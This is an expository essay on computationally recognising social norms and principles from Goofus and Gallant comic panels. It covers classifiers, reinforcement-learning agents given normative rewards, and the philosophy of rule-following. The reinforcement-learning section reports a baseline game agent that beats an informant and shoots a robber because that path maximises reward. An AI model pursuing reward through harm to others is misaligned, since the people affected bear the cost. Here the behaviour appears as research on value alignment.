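# Recognising social norms and the principles that actions follow, computationally

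## The task and its terms

Principle classification is a machine learning task in which a program receives a short description of what somebody did and is told whether the act was socially acceptable. The program must then name the general principle that the act follows or breaks, such as "be responsible". Researchers study the task as a small part of value alignment, the effort to build autonomous systems whose conduct agrees with human values. The best-defined version of the task uses *Goofus and Gallant*, an American comic strip that teaches young children how to behave.

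*The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example answer for a panel of the strip that reads "Gallant does his studying before watching TV". Gallant is the well-behaved boy of the pair, so the panel counts as "followed", meaning that his action conforms to social norms. The paper names two principles that fit, "be responsible" and "be compliant". Both are easy to defend, because a boy who studies first puts a duty before a pleasure and is very likely also following a parent's or teacher's rule. The sentence does not show which of these he had in mind, if either.

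If Goofus were in the same situation, he would presumably be watching television with his books shut. The panel would then count as "violated", but "be responsible" could still be the right answer, because the principle identifies what is at stake in the scene, while the compliance information records whether the boy followed it.

Stated formally, the task is a function of three inputs:

f(s, a, c) = p, where c ∈ {followed, violated} and p ∈ P = {p₁, …, pₙ}

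Here s is the scene description, a text stating who and what is present and visible. Crowd workers wrote these texts from the drawings, in plain declarative sentences and without guessing at anyone's feelings. One text describes two boys at a salad bar, the first on crutches, the second smiling and putting salad on the first boy's plate. The action description a states what the person does or says, and c is the compliance information. P is the label set, the fixed list of possible answers. It had 27 entries in the 2025 work, and 13 or 8 in an earlier version of the task. A typical classifier computes a probability for every principle in P, given s, a and c, and returns the most probable one.

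The compliance information is an input, so the model does not have to work out whether the boy behaved well. The function f returns a single principle, although the studying panel has at least two good answers. The 2025 dataset therefore stores two reference labels (answers that it counts as correct) for each panel.

### The comic strip

Garry Cleveland Myers, a psychologist who wrote a newspaper column for parents, created the strip for a magazine called *Children's Activities*. Many accounts say that it began there in 1940 and moved in 1946 to *Highlights for Children*, which Myers and his wife Caroline founded that year. However, the comics encyclopedia Lambiek says that the strip first appeared in 1938, as "The G-Twins", and moved to *Highlights* only in 1948, though it notes that some sources give 1940 for the first appearance. Mental Floss' *7 Engaging Facts About Goofus and Gallant*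 also gives 1938 and 1948, and explains that the Myerses first had to acquire the rights, which makes 1948 the more believable date for the move. The research papers on the strip don't settle the dates, since one of them has it running in *Highlights* from 1940, six years before The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the magazine's first issue.

The format has hardly changed. Two side-by-side panels show the same situation, usually with one sentence each. Goofus does the wrong thing in the left panel, and Gallant does the right thing in the other. The boys were elves with pointed ears until 1952, when they became ordinary children. The publisher, Highlights for Children (2006), says the feature is meant to prompt discussion of right and wrong behaviour.

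Dataset builders don't need to hire judges to label compliance, because the label follows from the character. Everything Gallant does counts as normative, meaning socially acceptable, and everything Goofus does counts as non-normative. Al Nahian and colleagues collected 1,387 texts in this way from strips published from 1995 to 2017, with images for 819 of them. They replaced the boys' names with pronouns so that a model could not infer the label from the name. They also argue that the material is cleaner than text from online forums such as Reddit, which several larger datasets of moral judgements use, because the writers of each strip set out to teach a particular lesson.

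The point about noise is fair, but a deliberate lesson still reflects the views of whoever wrote it. In an article for *The Atlantic*, excerpted on the website Bunk, the journalist Julie Beck describes reading decades of the strip at the Library of Congress and finding in it a record of how adults' expectations of children had shifted. Using only recent strips reduces this problem, but one American publisher still decided what Gallant would do.

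### Norm, principle and value

A social norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow, whether or not any law requires it. In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, Sripada and Stich (2012) count as a norm any rule that makes actions required, permissible or forbidden independently of legal and social institutions. They add that people who learn of a violation typically respond with anger, condemnation or blame. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has a stricter definition, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), in which people prefer to follow a social norm only if they expect others to follow it and believe that others think it ought to be followed. The entry classes brushing one's teeth in the morning as a habit because people do it whether or not they expect others to.

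The rule of studying before watching television may also fail Bicchieri's test, because a child can follow it whatever other children do. It passes Sripada and Stich's broader test, since a parent who finds the homework undone will probably be cross. Much of what the strip teaches is similarly domestic (chores, washing, eating sensibly), so the broader definition suits the strip better.

A principle is a general guideline that a particular action can follow or violate. *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2022), which first set the task on this strip, gives "Be polite to others" as an example. In this task, the principle is the label the model has to predict.

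A value is a broad goal that people consider worth pursuing. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of ten basic values is among the most widely used, distinguishes values from norms by their breadth. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) writes that values transcend specific actions and situations, while norms usually refer to particular ones. The European Social Survey (2023) gives the examples of honesty and obedience, which can matter at work or school, in sport and politics, and with family and strangers.

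All three notions apply to Gallant, the boy with his books. The norm is something like "finish your homework before you turn on the television", which names an occasion and an act. The principle "be responsible" names no occasion and would apply equally to feeding the dog. It may rest on the value of achievement or that of conformity, both of which are on Schwartz's list. Such values are things worth having, but they leave open what to do in a particular situation. Watching television also serves a value, hedonism. Schwartz holds that most behaviour bears on more than one value, and that people pursue competing values through different acts at different times, as Gallant does when he studies and then watches television.

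Usage in the field is looser than these definitions. Al Nahian and colleagues use "value" and "principle" interchangeably in the 2025 paper, and they took their list of principles from a taxonomy of values. This is understandable, because a value can often be rephrased as a principle. In the European Social Survey's example, obedience is a value, and "be compliant" is roughly the same idea written as an instruction. Norms are easier to distinguish. *Moral Stories*, a dataset of short crowdsourced stories, pairs each story with a norm such as "You should return a jar of sugar once borrowed". Al Nahian and colleagues contrast these norms, each tied to one situation, with their own broader principles.

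How much agreement to expect on a norm also depends on how generally it is stated. Sripada and Stich find that the norms of different societies cluster under common themes, while the specific rules vary enormously. Almost every society restricts harming others, but the Semai of the Malaysian rain forest forbid even insults, whereas the Yanomamö of South America permit violence to settle conflicts and admire displays of fighting bravado. They also warn against counting "murder is wrong" as a universal norm, because "murder" roughly means impermissible killing, which makes the sentence true by definition. The same caution applies to many principles in a label set. Almost everyone agrees that people should be responsible, but they disagree about which acts are responsible, and this disagreement affects every decision about whether the label fits a panel.

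Conventions and laws are related to social norms, and the strip touches on both. The usual example of a convention is walking on the right-hand side of the pavement. Neither side is better in itself, but people benefit from choosing the same one. *Social rules for agent systems* (Mellema, Jensen and Dignum, 2020) gives the philosopher David Lewis's definition, under which a pattern of behaviour is a convention in a population when it is common knowledge there that everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform provided that the others do. Someone who walks on the other side bumps into people, so no one needs to scold them. The paper also describes how a convention can become a norm. Once people regard keeping right as good in itself, they will keep right even when walking alone in the middle of the night. Studying before watching television doesn't solve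 a coordination problem, so it isn't a convention in Lewis's sense.

An institution writes a law down, sets penalties for breaking it, and can repeal it. For social norms, the philosopher Ryan Muldoon argues, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that there is no simple way to change one on purpose. The categories overlap, though. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Kelly, Westra and Setman, 2025) mentions the side of the road on which people drive as an informal rule that laws also contain. In the 2022 version of the task, being law-abiding is one of the principles a model can choose, so an act can violate both a law and a principle about laws.

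### How a program learns the labels

In supervised classification, a program learns to sort things from examples labelled with the right answer. A developer gives the program many labelled panels (the training set), and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers (its parameters) so that its guesses match the labels more often.

A program with enough parameters can match its training set by memorising, for example, that the sentence about studying goes with "be responsible", and still fail on a new sentence about feeding the dog. Developers therefore hold back some labelled examples, the test set, and measure performance only on those. In the 2025 work, Al Nahian and colleagues trained on 655 panels and kept 164 for testing. The 2022 team trained on 617 and kept 155. Both used about four fifths of their panels for training.

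Six hundred panels are far too few to teach a program English, so both teams started from a pretrained language model, whose parameters already reflect a very large amount of ordinary text. BERT, the model the 2025 team used for this task, was trained largely to predict words that its developers had hidden from sentences. Fine-tuning such a model means continuing its training on the much smaller labelled set, with an output for each principle in the list. The model learns about words like "studying" in the earlier training, so it only has to learn from the panels which kinds of sentence go with which label.

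In zero-shot use, the user describes the task in words to a general-purpose language model and asks for an answer, without training the model on labelled examples. Al Nahian and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Their prompt explained the task, listed the 27 principles with definitions, and then gave the scene, the action and the compliance information for one panel. They used GPT-4o to produce the reference labels, and then fine-tuned BERT to predict them. Measuring how well a zero-shot model performs still requires a test set with trustworthy answers.

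### Why the verdict is not enough

Work on this strip began with classifying sentences as acceptable or unacceptable. A version of BERT fine-tuned on the strip's sentences classifies about 94 per cent of unseen ones correctly. Identifying the principle as well could help when a system misjudges an action. Al Nahian and colleagues argued in 2022 that such mistakes are hard to explain or remedy if the system does not recognise the specific principle involved. They make a related criticism of Delphi, a 2021 model that judges the morality of everyday situations without giving the norm or principle behind its judgement.

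Suppose a program judges a boy watching television and returns "unacceptable". He may have left his homework undone, the television may be loud while his sister sleeps next door, or his mother may have called him to dinner twice. He should do something different in each case, and the verdict does not distinguish between them. A principle such as "be responsible" or "be considerate" would at least narrow down the reason. It would also help a developer diagnose the program's errors. If the boy had finished his homework and the program still returned "unacceptable", the principle "be responsible" would give the developer reason to suspect that the program had missed the word "finished".

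How useful this is depends on how much guidance a principle contains. "Be responsible" does not specify "turn that off and open your book", so a system needs something closer to a norm, with the occasion and the act filled in. The strip also shows whether the action complied with the principle. Outside the comic, a system would have to judge that first, and if it mistook a good action for a violation, it would look for a principle that the action had not violated. The experiments in the two papers measure how often a model picks the right label. Testing whether an agent that has the label then behaves any better would take a different experiment.

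## Judging whether an action is acceptable

In 2019, researchers at the University of Kentucky and the Georgia Institute of Technology had a program label single sentences from the comic strip as normative or non-normative. For this strip, that amounts to working out which boy the sentence is about. The task was easier than naming principles, which they asked a program to do later. They also went on to use the resulting classifier to train other programs, so its mistakes can affect those programs too.

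### The first classifier

In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2020) used the collection of 1,387 sentences without the boys' names, training their models on half and testing them on the other half. The work first appeared in December 2019 and uses models from that period.

Fine-tuned BERT gave 90.8 per cent of the unseen sentences the same label as the strip. Without training on the strip, BERT scored 61.4 per cent, not far above guessing on a test set that splits almost evenly. Two older network designs, trained on the strip but without a pretrained language model, scored 75.4 and 68.7 per cent. The best classifier needed both pretraining on general English and the 690 or so labelled sentences.

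The team also asked 20 people to label sentences from the strip, and their answers agreed with it 81.8 per cent of the time. BERT scored higher, but that doesn't mean it understands manners better than people do, because it had trained on hundreds of examples of what this strip's writers approve of, and the paper mentions no such practice for the participants. The participants may also have applied a different standard. They followed the same protocol as the people who labelled the team's other datasets, and the team told those people to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context. Gallant is often surprisingly good, so the participants may have hesitated to call his behaviour normative. The scores fit this explanation, since 92.5 per cent of the sentences that participants called normative were Gallant's, but they gave that label to only 76.8 per cent of his sentences.

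The human scores should be read with some caution. The paper reports a Matthews correlation (a measure of agreement from −1 to 1) of 0.277 for the participants, but their other scores imply about 0.65 if all the scores come from the same pool of answers.

### Transfer to other stories

The team wanted to give other systems a "value-aligned prior", a starting assumption about which acts are acceptable. That requires a classifier that works on sentences unlike the strip's. The team first tested the classifier on *Plotto*, a 1928 book of plot ideas for writers, after removing the overtly racist and misogynistic entries. The second test used events from fan-written summaries of science fiction such as *Star Trek* and *Doctor Who*.

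Five crowd workers labelled each item. The team kept a *Plotto* item if at least four agreed (555 of 900) and a science-fiction item only if all five agreed (445 of 800), so both tests leave out the cases people disagree on most.

The results depend heavily on whether the classifier was trained further on the new material. The second column of the table is calculated from the published scores, since accuracy, precision and recall together determine how common each label is in a test set.

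| Test | Always choosing the commoner label | Best zero-shot accuracy | Best accuracy after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Plotto* | 74.5% | 74.1% (BERT) | 83.8% (BERT and XLNet) |
| Science fiction | 62.8% | 73.1% (XLNet) | 87.4% (BERT) |

On *Plotto*, the published scores fit a test set of 278 phrases, of which 71 carry the rarer label. A program that always chose the more common label would get 207 right, and zero-shot BERT got 206. BERT had still learned something, because it found 38 of the 71 rarer cases, though it also wrongly gave that label to 39 others. XLNet, another pretrained language model of the same generation, did better on science fiction, scoring about ten points above always choosing the more common label. BERT scored only 65.0 per cent on science fiction, but XLNet scored only 54.3 per cent on *Plotto*. Someone with no labels for a new kind of text would not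 know which model to use.

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) misreport these results in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, giving 83 and 85 per cent as the accuracy on zero-shot transfer. In the 2020 tables, no zero-shot score exceeds 74.1 per cent, and every score above 80 per cent comes from a model trained further on the new stories.

Another follow-up gives more reason to doubt zero-shot use. In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) tested the strip's classifier on ROCstories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday life. It transferred poorly, even though going for a jog or taking a test at school is much closer to Gallant's world than a space station is, and they had to collect new labels and train a separate classifier. Peng and colleagues note that most events in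 these stories have no strong connection with norms. The strip contains only good and bad examples, so a classifier trained on it has no label for neutral events such as going for a jog.

### The 2025 results

In their 2025 paper, Al Nahian and colleagues returned to the two-way task and added the pictures. A model given only the image was correct on 72.3 per cent of test panels, and a model given only the sentence was correct on 72.9 per cent. A third model turned the image and the sentence into two lists of numbers, mapped both into a shared space and classified the combination. It was correct on 76.8 per cent.

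The paper calls this last improvement significant, but it is small. The percentages fit a test set of 155 panels, although the paper lists 164. If there were 155, the combined model got 119 right and the text-only model got 113, a difference that could easily be luck. The team removed the boys' names from the text but describes no equivalent step for the drawings, in which the same two boys appear every month. An image model could therefore get some panels right by recognising Goofus, without learning anything about behaviour.

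The text results are harder to explain. A BERT classifier trained on the full text collection, which includes sentences without a usable picture, scored 94.1 per cent, 21 points above the text model just described. It had 832 training examples instead of 655, but 27 per cent more data hardly explains such a large gain, especially as the 2019 model had reached 90.8 per cent with only about 40 more sentences than the weaker 2025 model.

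Al Nahian and colleagues present the larger collection as a chance to explore the text further, and take the high score as evidence of the dataset's quality. They don't explain why the model trained on the smaller collection did so much worse. The smaller test set had less balanced labels, which made it slightly easier to guess, so label balance doesn't explain the gap. The training settings may have differed, or more of the matched Goofus and Gallant panels may have been divided between the training and test sets. Training both models in the same way and testing them on the same sentences would show whether the larger collection itself makes the difference. For now, the 94 per cent score comes from one particular split, and it would be unwise to expect it elsewhere.

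The team also ran a ready-made sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative in tone, on the larger collection. It scored 62.5 per cent. Researchers sometimes use tone as a stand-in for acceptability because sentiment labels are plentiful, but this result suggests that they shouldn't. Peng and colleagues had found much the same with 600 sentences, half from science-fiction summaries and half machine-written. The tone label conflicted with the acceptability label in 46.9 per cent of cases. Both labels came from software, so the figure doesn't show which was wrong, but tone and acceptability can differ, for example when a thief is delighted with his haul or a boy politely delivers bad news.

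### Using the verdict as a reward

A classifier's labels can also be used to train other programs. Peng and colleagues did this with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019. The classifier labelled each sentence GPT-2 wrote, and unacceptable sentences increased the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. Human readers judged the output, and the share of non-normative sentences fell from 58 to 23 per cent for ROCstories, from 73 to 53 per cent for *Plotto* and from 27 to 18 per cent for science fiction. The largest drop, for ROCstories, came with a classifier that was not trained on the Goofus and Gallant strip.

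The 2021 study moved from sentences to actions, using reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase those rewards. Al Nahian and colleagues built three small text-based games in which the agent reads a description of its location and picks from a list of permitted actions.

In Playground World, the agent is a child getting ready for a match. It earns rewards for collecting its kit and joining the team meeting, but none for helping or annoying teammates. In Superhero World, it must stop a bank robbery. Beating an informant and shooting the robber is quicker than doing the informant a favour and persuading the robber to surrender. In Clerk World, it stamps forms in a post office, and each time it helps a customer or colleague, it loses the chance of a reward for one of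 the forms.

Crowd workers wrote three descriptive sentences for every action, partly because the classifier reads sentences and not game commands. For each sentence, the classifier produces a score N for normative and a score M for non-normative. The team tried three ways of using them, alongside a baseline agent that ignored them:

- GG-pos multiplies the game's reward E by the normative score, so that the agent learns from R = E × N.
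- GG-mix uses the difference between the scores, R = E × (N − M).
- GG-shaped leaves the reward alone and changes the choice of action. The agent's own score A for each permitted action becomes A′ = A × (N − M), and the agent then picks an action at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely.

In Playground World and Superhero World, every agent learned to collect the maximum game reward. The baseline took the violent short cut against the robbers, while GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the longer, peaceful route. GG-shaped did so less consistently. In Clerk World, by contrast, GG-pos and GG-mix hardly helped anyone, while GG-shaped helped far more often but reached only about 40 per cent of the highest game score observed.

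Al Nahian and colleagues attribute the failure in Clerk World to a normative reward that was too small to make up for the lost forms. The equations suggest a simpler reason, which is that GG-pos and GG-mix multiply the game reward by a score, and helping a customer earns no game reward to multiply. This explanation fits Playground World less well, because about 40 per cent of GG-pos's actions there were ones the researchers counted as normative, although these earned no game reward either.

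As printed, the formula for GG-shaped can make an unlikely and unacceptable action more likely. This is because the agent's score A can be negative, and multiplying a negative score by a negative verdict gives a positive number.

The larger problem is the quality of the classifier's judgements. Its average confidence differs only slightly between actions across the three games. It rated beating the informant as slightly "non-normative", as one would hope, but it did the same for walking north. It rated annoying teammates as slightly "normative", and shooting the robbers as slightly more normative than prompting them to surrender. The classifier was used zero-shot, and these results seem consistent with the *Plotto* scores.

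The wording of the descriptions also affected the agent's behaviour. The team trained GG-mix in Superhero World separately on each of three sets of descriptions, keeping the actions the same. The agent strongly preferred peaceful actions with two of the sets, but mixed peaceful and violent ones with the third because the classifier had misread some of the sentences.

The measure of success is also loose. The researchers counted any permitted action as normative if it was neither part of the shortest solution nor a cause of failure. Taken literally, that includes annoying a teammate, so some of the 40 per cent in Playground World may not be good behaviour. The study shows that a classifier's output can change an agent's behaviour, but it gives much weaker evidence that a classifier trained on a comic strip improves that behaviour.

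A more recent method, described in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), keeps the idea behind GG-shaped but replaces the single verdict with separate classifiers for power, disutility and several kinds of ethical violation. The agents are trained purely to score points in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games, and the classifiers adjust their action probabilities during play without retraining the agents. The classifiers learned from other games in the same collection and averaged 88.8 per cent accuracy on the test games. This approach requires labelled games, but it avoids applying judgements learned from a children's magazine to a scene such as a bank robbery.

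### Two acts in one sentence

Some panels would be difficult even for a perfect classifier. In one, a boy says "I think I broke your camera, Dad. I'm sorry". Al Nahian and colleagues report that their model performs poorly on such cases, because breaking the camera is not normative but apologising instead of hiding the damage is commendable. The dataset counts the sentence as normative if it is Gallant's, which it almost certainly is.

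The boy did two things at different times, so it would be wrong to call this a borderline action. He damaged something that belonged to his father, which counts against him if he was careless, and he then owned up, which honesty requires. Different principles apply to the two acts and lead to opposite judgments, but the classifier can return only one label for the sentence.

The researchers had already had this problem with the science-fiction summaries, where some sentences contained both acceptable and unacceptable events. They divided those sentences by hand before anyone labelled them. Doing the same to the strip would remove its main advantage, which is that nobody has to label it, because both halves of the camera sentence describe Gallant. Under a rule that everything Gallant does is normative, breaking the camera would be labelled normative too.

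A finer scale is another possible remedy. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, criticise two-way labels for missing the gradations in everyday judgement. They paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview, and asked 555 Americans to rate the appropriateness of a selection of the pairs from 0 to 9. When asked to predict the average ratings, GPT-4.5 came closer than any participant's own ratings did. GPT-5 later did better than 97.8 per cent of participants. The comparison slightly favours the models, since they were asked to predict the average while each person gave a personal rating. The models also made some strange errors. For example, GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7 for reading in church, which people rated 6.4.

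Graded ratings suit behaviour like this, where people differ over how much of a lapse it is. They don't help with the camera, because a rating of 5 would describe both the breakage and the apology poorly, and it would look the same as the rating for something nobody minds much either way.

The researchers responded by asking for the reason behind the verdict. *Practical Value Alignment Using GPT-4o (and T5)* (Harrison, 2024), a set of slides for an ethics workshop, lists "Black and White Morality" as an issue with the two-way classifier and then turns to extracting principles. A principle such as honesty at least identifies which of the boy's acts the strip is praising. But the principle task still assigns a single compliance value to the whole panel. When that value is "followed", a model can correctly answer "honesty", but that answer cannot also account for the broken camera.

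## What it means for an action to follow a principle

When a boy admits to his father that he broke the camera and a model answers "honesty", the answer could mean any of three things:

- The action accords with the principle. Owning up is what honesty requires, whatever the boy's reason for doing it.
- The boy acted because of the principle. He owned up because it was the honest thing to do.
- Observers would cite the principle in judging the action. Someone praising the boy would mention his honesty.

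Suppose his sister saw him drop the camera and was about to tell. He might then confess only to speak before she did. His confession would still accord with honesty, and his father might praise him for it, but honesty would not be the reason he spoke.

### The honest shopkeeper

An action can accord with a principle without being done from that principle. The standard illustration is Kant's shopkeeper, who charges inexperienced customers the same prices as everyone else. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant holds that conforming to the moral law is not enough to make an act morally good. In the translation in *Primary texts for Kantian ethics*, the shopkeeper may sell as cheaply to children as to others simply to avoid losing trade. The customers get honest service, but nobody can infer from it that the shopkeeper acted on a principle of honesty.

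The philosopher David Velleman illustrates the contrast with two shopkeepers. One gives correct change because he wants to attract more customers, while the other would prefer to short-change people and refrains solely because it is forbidden. Both give customers the same change, but they would probably treat a tourist who was never coming back differently, since the first shopkeeper would have no trade to lose. This is part of why motive matters to Kant, who calls conformity without the right motive "only very contingent" in the older translation on Lumen Learning.

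Kant thought it fairly easy to tell that the shopkeeper was acting from self-interest rather than duty. In the passage that University of Notre Dame's *Do Your Duty* reproduces, he finds it much harder to tell the motives apart when a person also has a direct inclination to do what duty asks. The boy at the salad bar is such a case. He smiles as he serves his friend on crutches, so he may be acting on a principle of helpfulness, or he may simply like his friend, or both. Kant later concedes, in the text on Saylor Academy, that nobody can produce a certain example of someone acting from pure duty.

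### What the labels record

The people who labelled the comic strip did not have to settle any of this, because they were not asked why the boy did it. In the 2022 study, Al Nahian and colleagues gave annotators the picture, its description and the quotation, without saying which boy the picture showed, and asked which "social principle" the character upheld or violated. For the 2025 dataset, Al Nahian and colleagues showed reviewers two principles that GPT-4o had proposed and asked which one the action upheld or violated.

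The Goofus panels show most clearly that the labels do not record motives. His neglected homework can also be labelled "Be responsible", but nobody would think he neglected it because of that principle, unless he was defying it on purpose.

Mere accord with a principle is too weak to explain the labels either. The 2022 team showed its annotators example principles such as "Don't steal", "Nonviolent" and "Don't talk to strangers". A boy who studies before watching television complies with all three, but no sensible annotator would choose any of them. Annotators pick the principle that seems to be at issue, the one they would mention when praising or criticising the boy. The labels therefore capture the third claim, about what observers would cite. Observers can differ, and the annotators often chose different principles for the same panel.

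### Many rules fit the same behaviour

In the shopkeeper example, the observer has a principle in mind and wonders whether it motivated the shopkeeper. A more general problem is how behaviour could ever show which rule someone is following. Ludwig Wittgenstein raises this problem in sections 185 to 242 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and Saul Kripke gave it its best-known form in a 1982 book.

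Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains Kripke's example. Take a person who has only ever added numbers below 57, and define a function called quaddition:

quadd(x, y) = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits addition and quaddition equally well. For 68 + 57, an adder should answer 125 and a quadder 5. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that the person was adding all along. Replying that the person had learned a general instruction doesn't help, because the words of the instruction are open to deviant readings too.

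Applied to the comic strip, a modest version of the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Any finite stretch of behaviour accords with many different rules.
2. The description of a panel contains only behaviour.
3. So the description alone does not fix which rule the boy was following.

The first premise is easy to accept for the boy with his books. He may be following "study before television", "get unpleasant things over with first", "do what Mum said at breakfast", or even "study first until you turn twelve, and never again after that". The last rule is similar to quaddition and isn't worth worrying about. The first three cause more trouble in practice, because a real boy might be following any of them.

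The second premise is true of the scene descriptions by design, since they may mention a frown but not sadness. The captions are less strict, because they can quote a boy giving his reason. "I promised Mum I'd finish this first" would narrow the candidates considerably, although a boy might say this because he thinks it will please his mother. Neither the caption about studying nor the compliance information gives a reason. So the conclusion holds for this panel and others like it, but it may hold only partly for a panel whose caption quotes a reason.

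Kripke's sceptic goes much further. Even given complete knowledge of the person's past behaviour and the contents of their mind, she finds nothing that singles out addition as what they meant. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, her conclusion is that no fact about a speaker's behavioural, mental or social life determines what they mean by their words. Kripke did not endorse this conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* describes him as presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him. Someone who thinks the sceptic is wrong can still accept the modest version, which allows that the boy had a definite reason and claims only that the panel leaves it out.

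### Replies, and the evidence they call for

Wittgenstein's own response appeals to shared practice. In section 198, he writes that a person goes by a signpost only insofar as there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. In section 199, he denies that there could have been only one occasion on which anyone obeyed a rule. In section 202, he adds that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it, a distinction that would make no sense if each person were the sole judge of what their rule required. Kripke develops this into what he calls a sceptical solution. On one reading, people are entitled to say that Jones means addition by "+" when his answers agree with the community's often enough and even his mistakes look like ordinary slips in adding.

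The evidence for this reply would be a record of what the community's members do on many occasions, how they train children, and what they correct. Such a record would rule out "study first until you turn twelve", because no one teaches or enforces that rule. It would not show whether the boy is acting on "be responsible" or "be compliant", because parents teach both. Shared practice determines only which rules are available and what counts as following them. The record is, however, the right kind of evidence for which principle observers would cite, which is why someone who grew up with such parents can label the panel at a glance.

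The sceptical solution also has a difficulty that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Paul Boghossian. If we accept the sceptic's conclusion and treat every statement about following a rule as false, there is no fact about whether anyone follows the solution's own rule, which is to say "Jones means addition" only when his answers agree with ours. This is a serious objection to that way of defending Kripke's solution, but it is less damaging to Wittgenstein's remarks about custom, which don't depend on denying that people follow rules.

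A different reply appeals to dispositions, or what the person would do in cases that have not come up. An adder is disposed to answer 125 and a quadder to answer 5, so the two differ even before anyone asks. One of Kripke's three objections is that human dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too large for anybody to grasp, and a variant of quaddition could differ from addition only for those numbers. The philosopher Simon Blackburn answers that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it arrived. Boghossian replies that the glass would still be the same sort of object there, whereas a person would need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers, and anyone with such a brain could also beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

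Another objection is that if dispositions settle what a person means, her consistent mistakes count as correct answers. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19. On the dispositional view, she means some function other than addition by "+", and 28 is the right value of that function. Kripke's remaining objection is that a rule determines what a person should answer, whereas a disposition is only a fact about what she will answer.

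For conduct, the objection about error matters most. A child may sincerely try to keep a tidy room but never look under the bed. His dispositions fit the rule "tidy everything except under the bed", but he would be embarrassed if someone looked there, which suggests that he accepts the wider rule of tidying the whole room. The objection from finitude matters much less, because to tell tidiness from obedience, an observer only needs to see the child in a few suitably different situations and see how he takes correction.

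One can also judge whether an action follows a principle by the agent's reasons, which is closest to what Kant had in mind. The obvious way to learn those reasons is to ask. But Wittgenstein warns in section 211 that "my reasons will soon give out", and says in section 217 that someone who has run out of justifications is inclined to say, "This is simply what I do." People can also be mistaken about their motives, or flatter themselves. Their answers are more believable when their behaviour changes in the way the stated reason predicts.

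Psychologists and economists test for this by removing the competing motives. Sripada and Stich argue that people comply with norms partly as an end in itself, but they admit that a sceptic can easily invent a selfish motive for any good deed, so they rely on experiments. In one, a 2002 study by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, 240 people played an investment game in groups of four. Each player had 20 units to keep or invest, and every unit invested paid 0.4 units to each member of the group. If all four invested everything, each ended with 32 units, but a player who kept everything while the others invested everything ended with 44. The players were anonymous and changed groups after every round, so they could not earn a reputation for generosity. They still invested much more than self-interested players would. When the rules let them pay to punish others, 84.3 per cent did so at least once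 in six rounds.

The game is good evidence that something besides self-interest motivated the players. It doesn't show whether a particular player invested out of fairness, reciprocity or kindness, which would have different labels in a dataset of principles.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI agents, treating rival theories of compliance as hypotheses that predict different behaviour. If agents comply because they expect penalties, compliance should rise with the size and likelihood of the penalty, and the rule's wording should make no difference. If authority matters in its own right, a mandate from a recognised authority should produce more compliance than the same constraint presented as a calculation of negative consequences. An experimenter can vary the penalty, the source and the wording separately, whereas all three are fixed in a comic panel.

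### Learning a norm from repeated observation

Observers who cannot run experiments can still watch for longer. Researchers in multi-agent systems, who study groups of interacting programs, call the problem norm identification: a newcomer has to work out a group's rules from what its members do. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, solve it with Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. For a candidate norm N, observed acts a₁, …, aₙ and observed sanctions s₁, …, sₙ, the idea is:

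P(N | acts, sanctions) ∝ P(N) × ∏ₜ P(aₜ | N) × P(sₜ | aₜ, N)

P(N) is the prior, the probability of the norm before any observations. Each factor after it is a likelihood, the probability of seeing that act or sanction if the norm held. The posterior is the revised probability of the norm. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the products must be scaled to add up to 1 to give the posteriors. A sanction here is any sign of punishment or disapproval, and sₜ also records when there was none.

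That scaling works only if exactly one candidate is true, but a society can have several norms at once. Cranefield and colleagues therefore compare each norm separately with the hypothesis that there are no norms, using odds:

odds(N | data) = prior odds(N) × P(data | N) / P(data | no norms)

The agents travel through a network of points, and the norms are rules such as "never visit this point" or "after this point, go directly to that one". The observer knows the available routes and the agent's goal. It assumes that an agent first decides whether to comply, then chooses at random among the permitted routes if it complies, or among all the routes if it doesn't.

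Suppose there are two routes, a norm forbids one of them, and 99 per cent of travellers comply. A traveller takes the permitted route with probability 0.995 if the norm exists and 0.5 if it doesn't, so seeing a traveller take that route roughly doubles the odds that the norm exists. Seeing one take the forbidden route divides the odds by 100. In the experiments, others notice a violation with probability 0.99 and then punish it with probability 0.99, while unprovoked punishment has a probability of 0.01 at each step. A punishment straight after the forbidden move therefore multiplies the odds by about 98, which almost cancels the evidence from the move.

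Sanctions are stronger evidence of a norm when people break it more often. If 30 per cent of travellers ignore the norm, seeing someone make the forbidden move cuts the odds that the norm exists only to three tenths of their earlier value, and seeing the move and its punishment together multiplies those odds by about 29. In the experiments, too, sanctions had a larger effect when violations were common.

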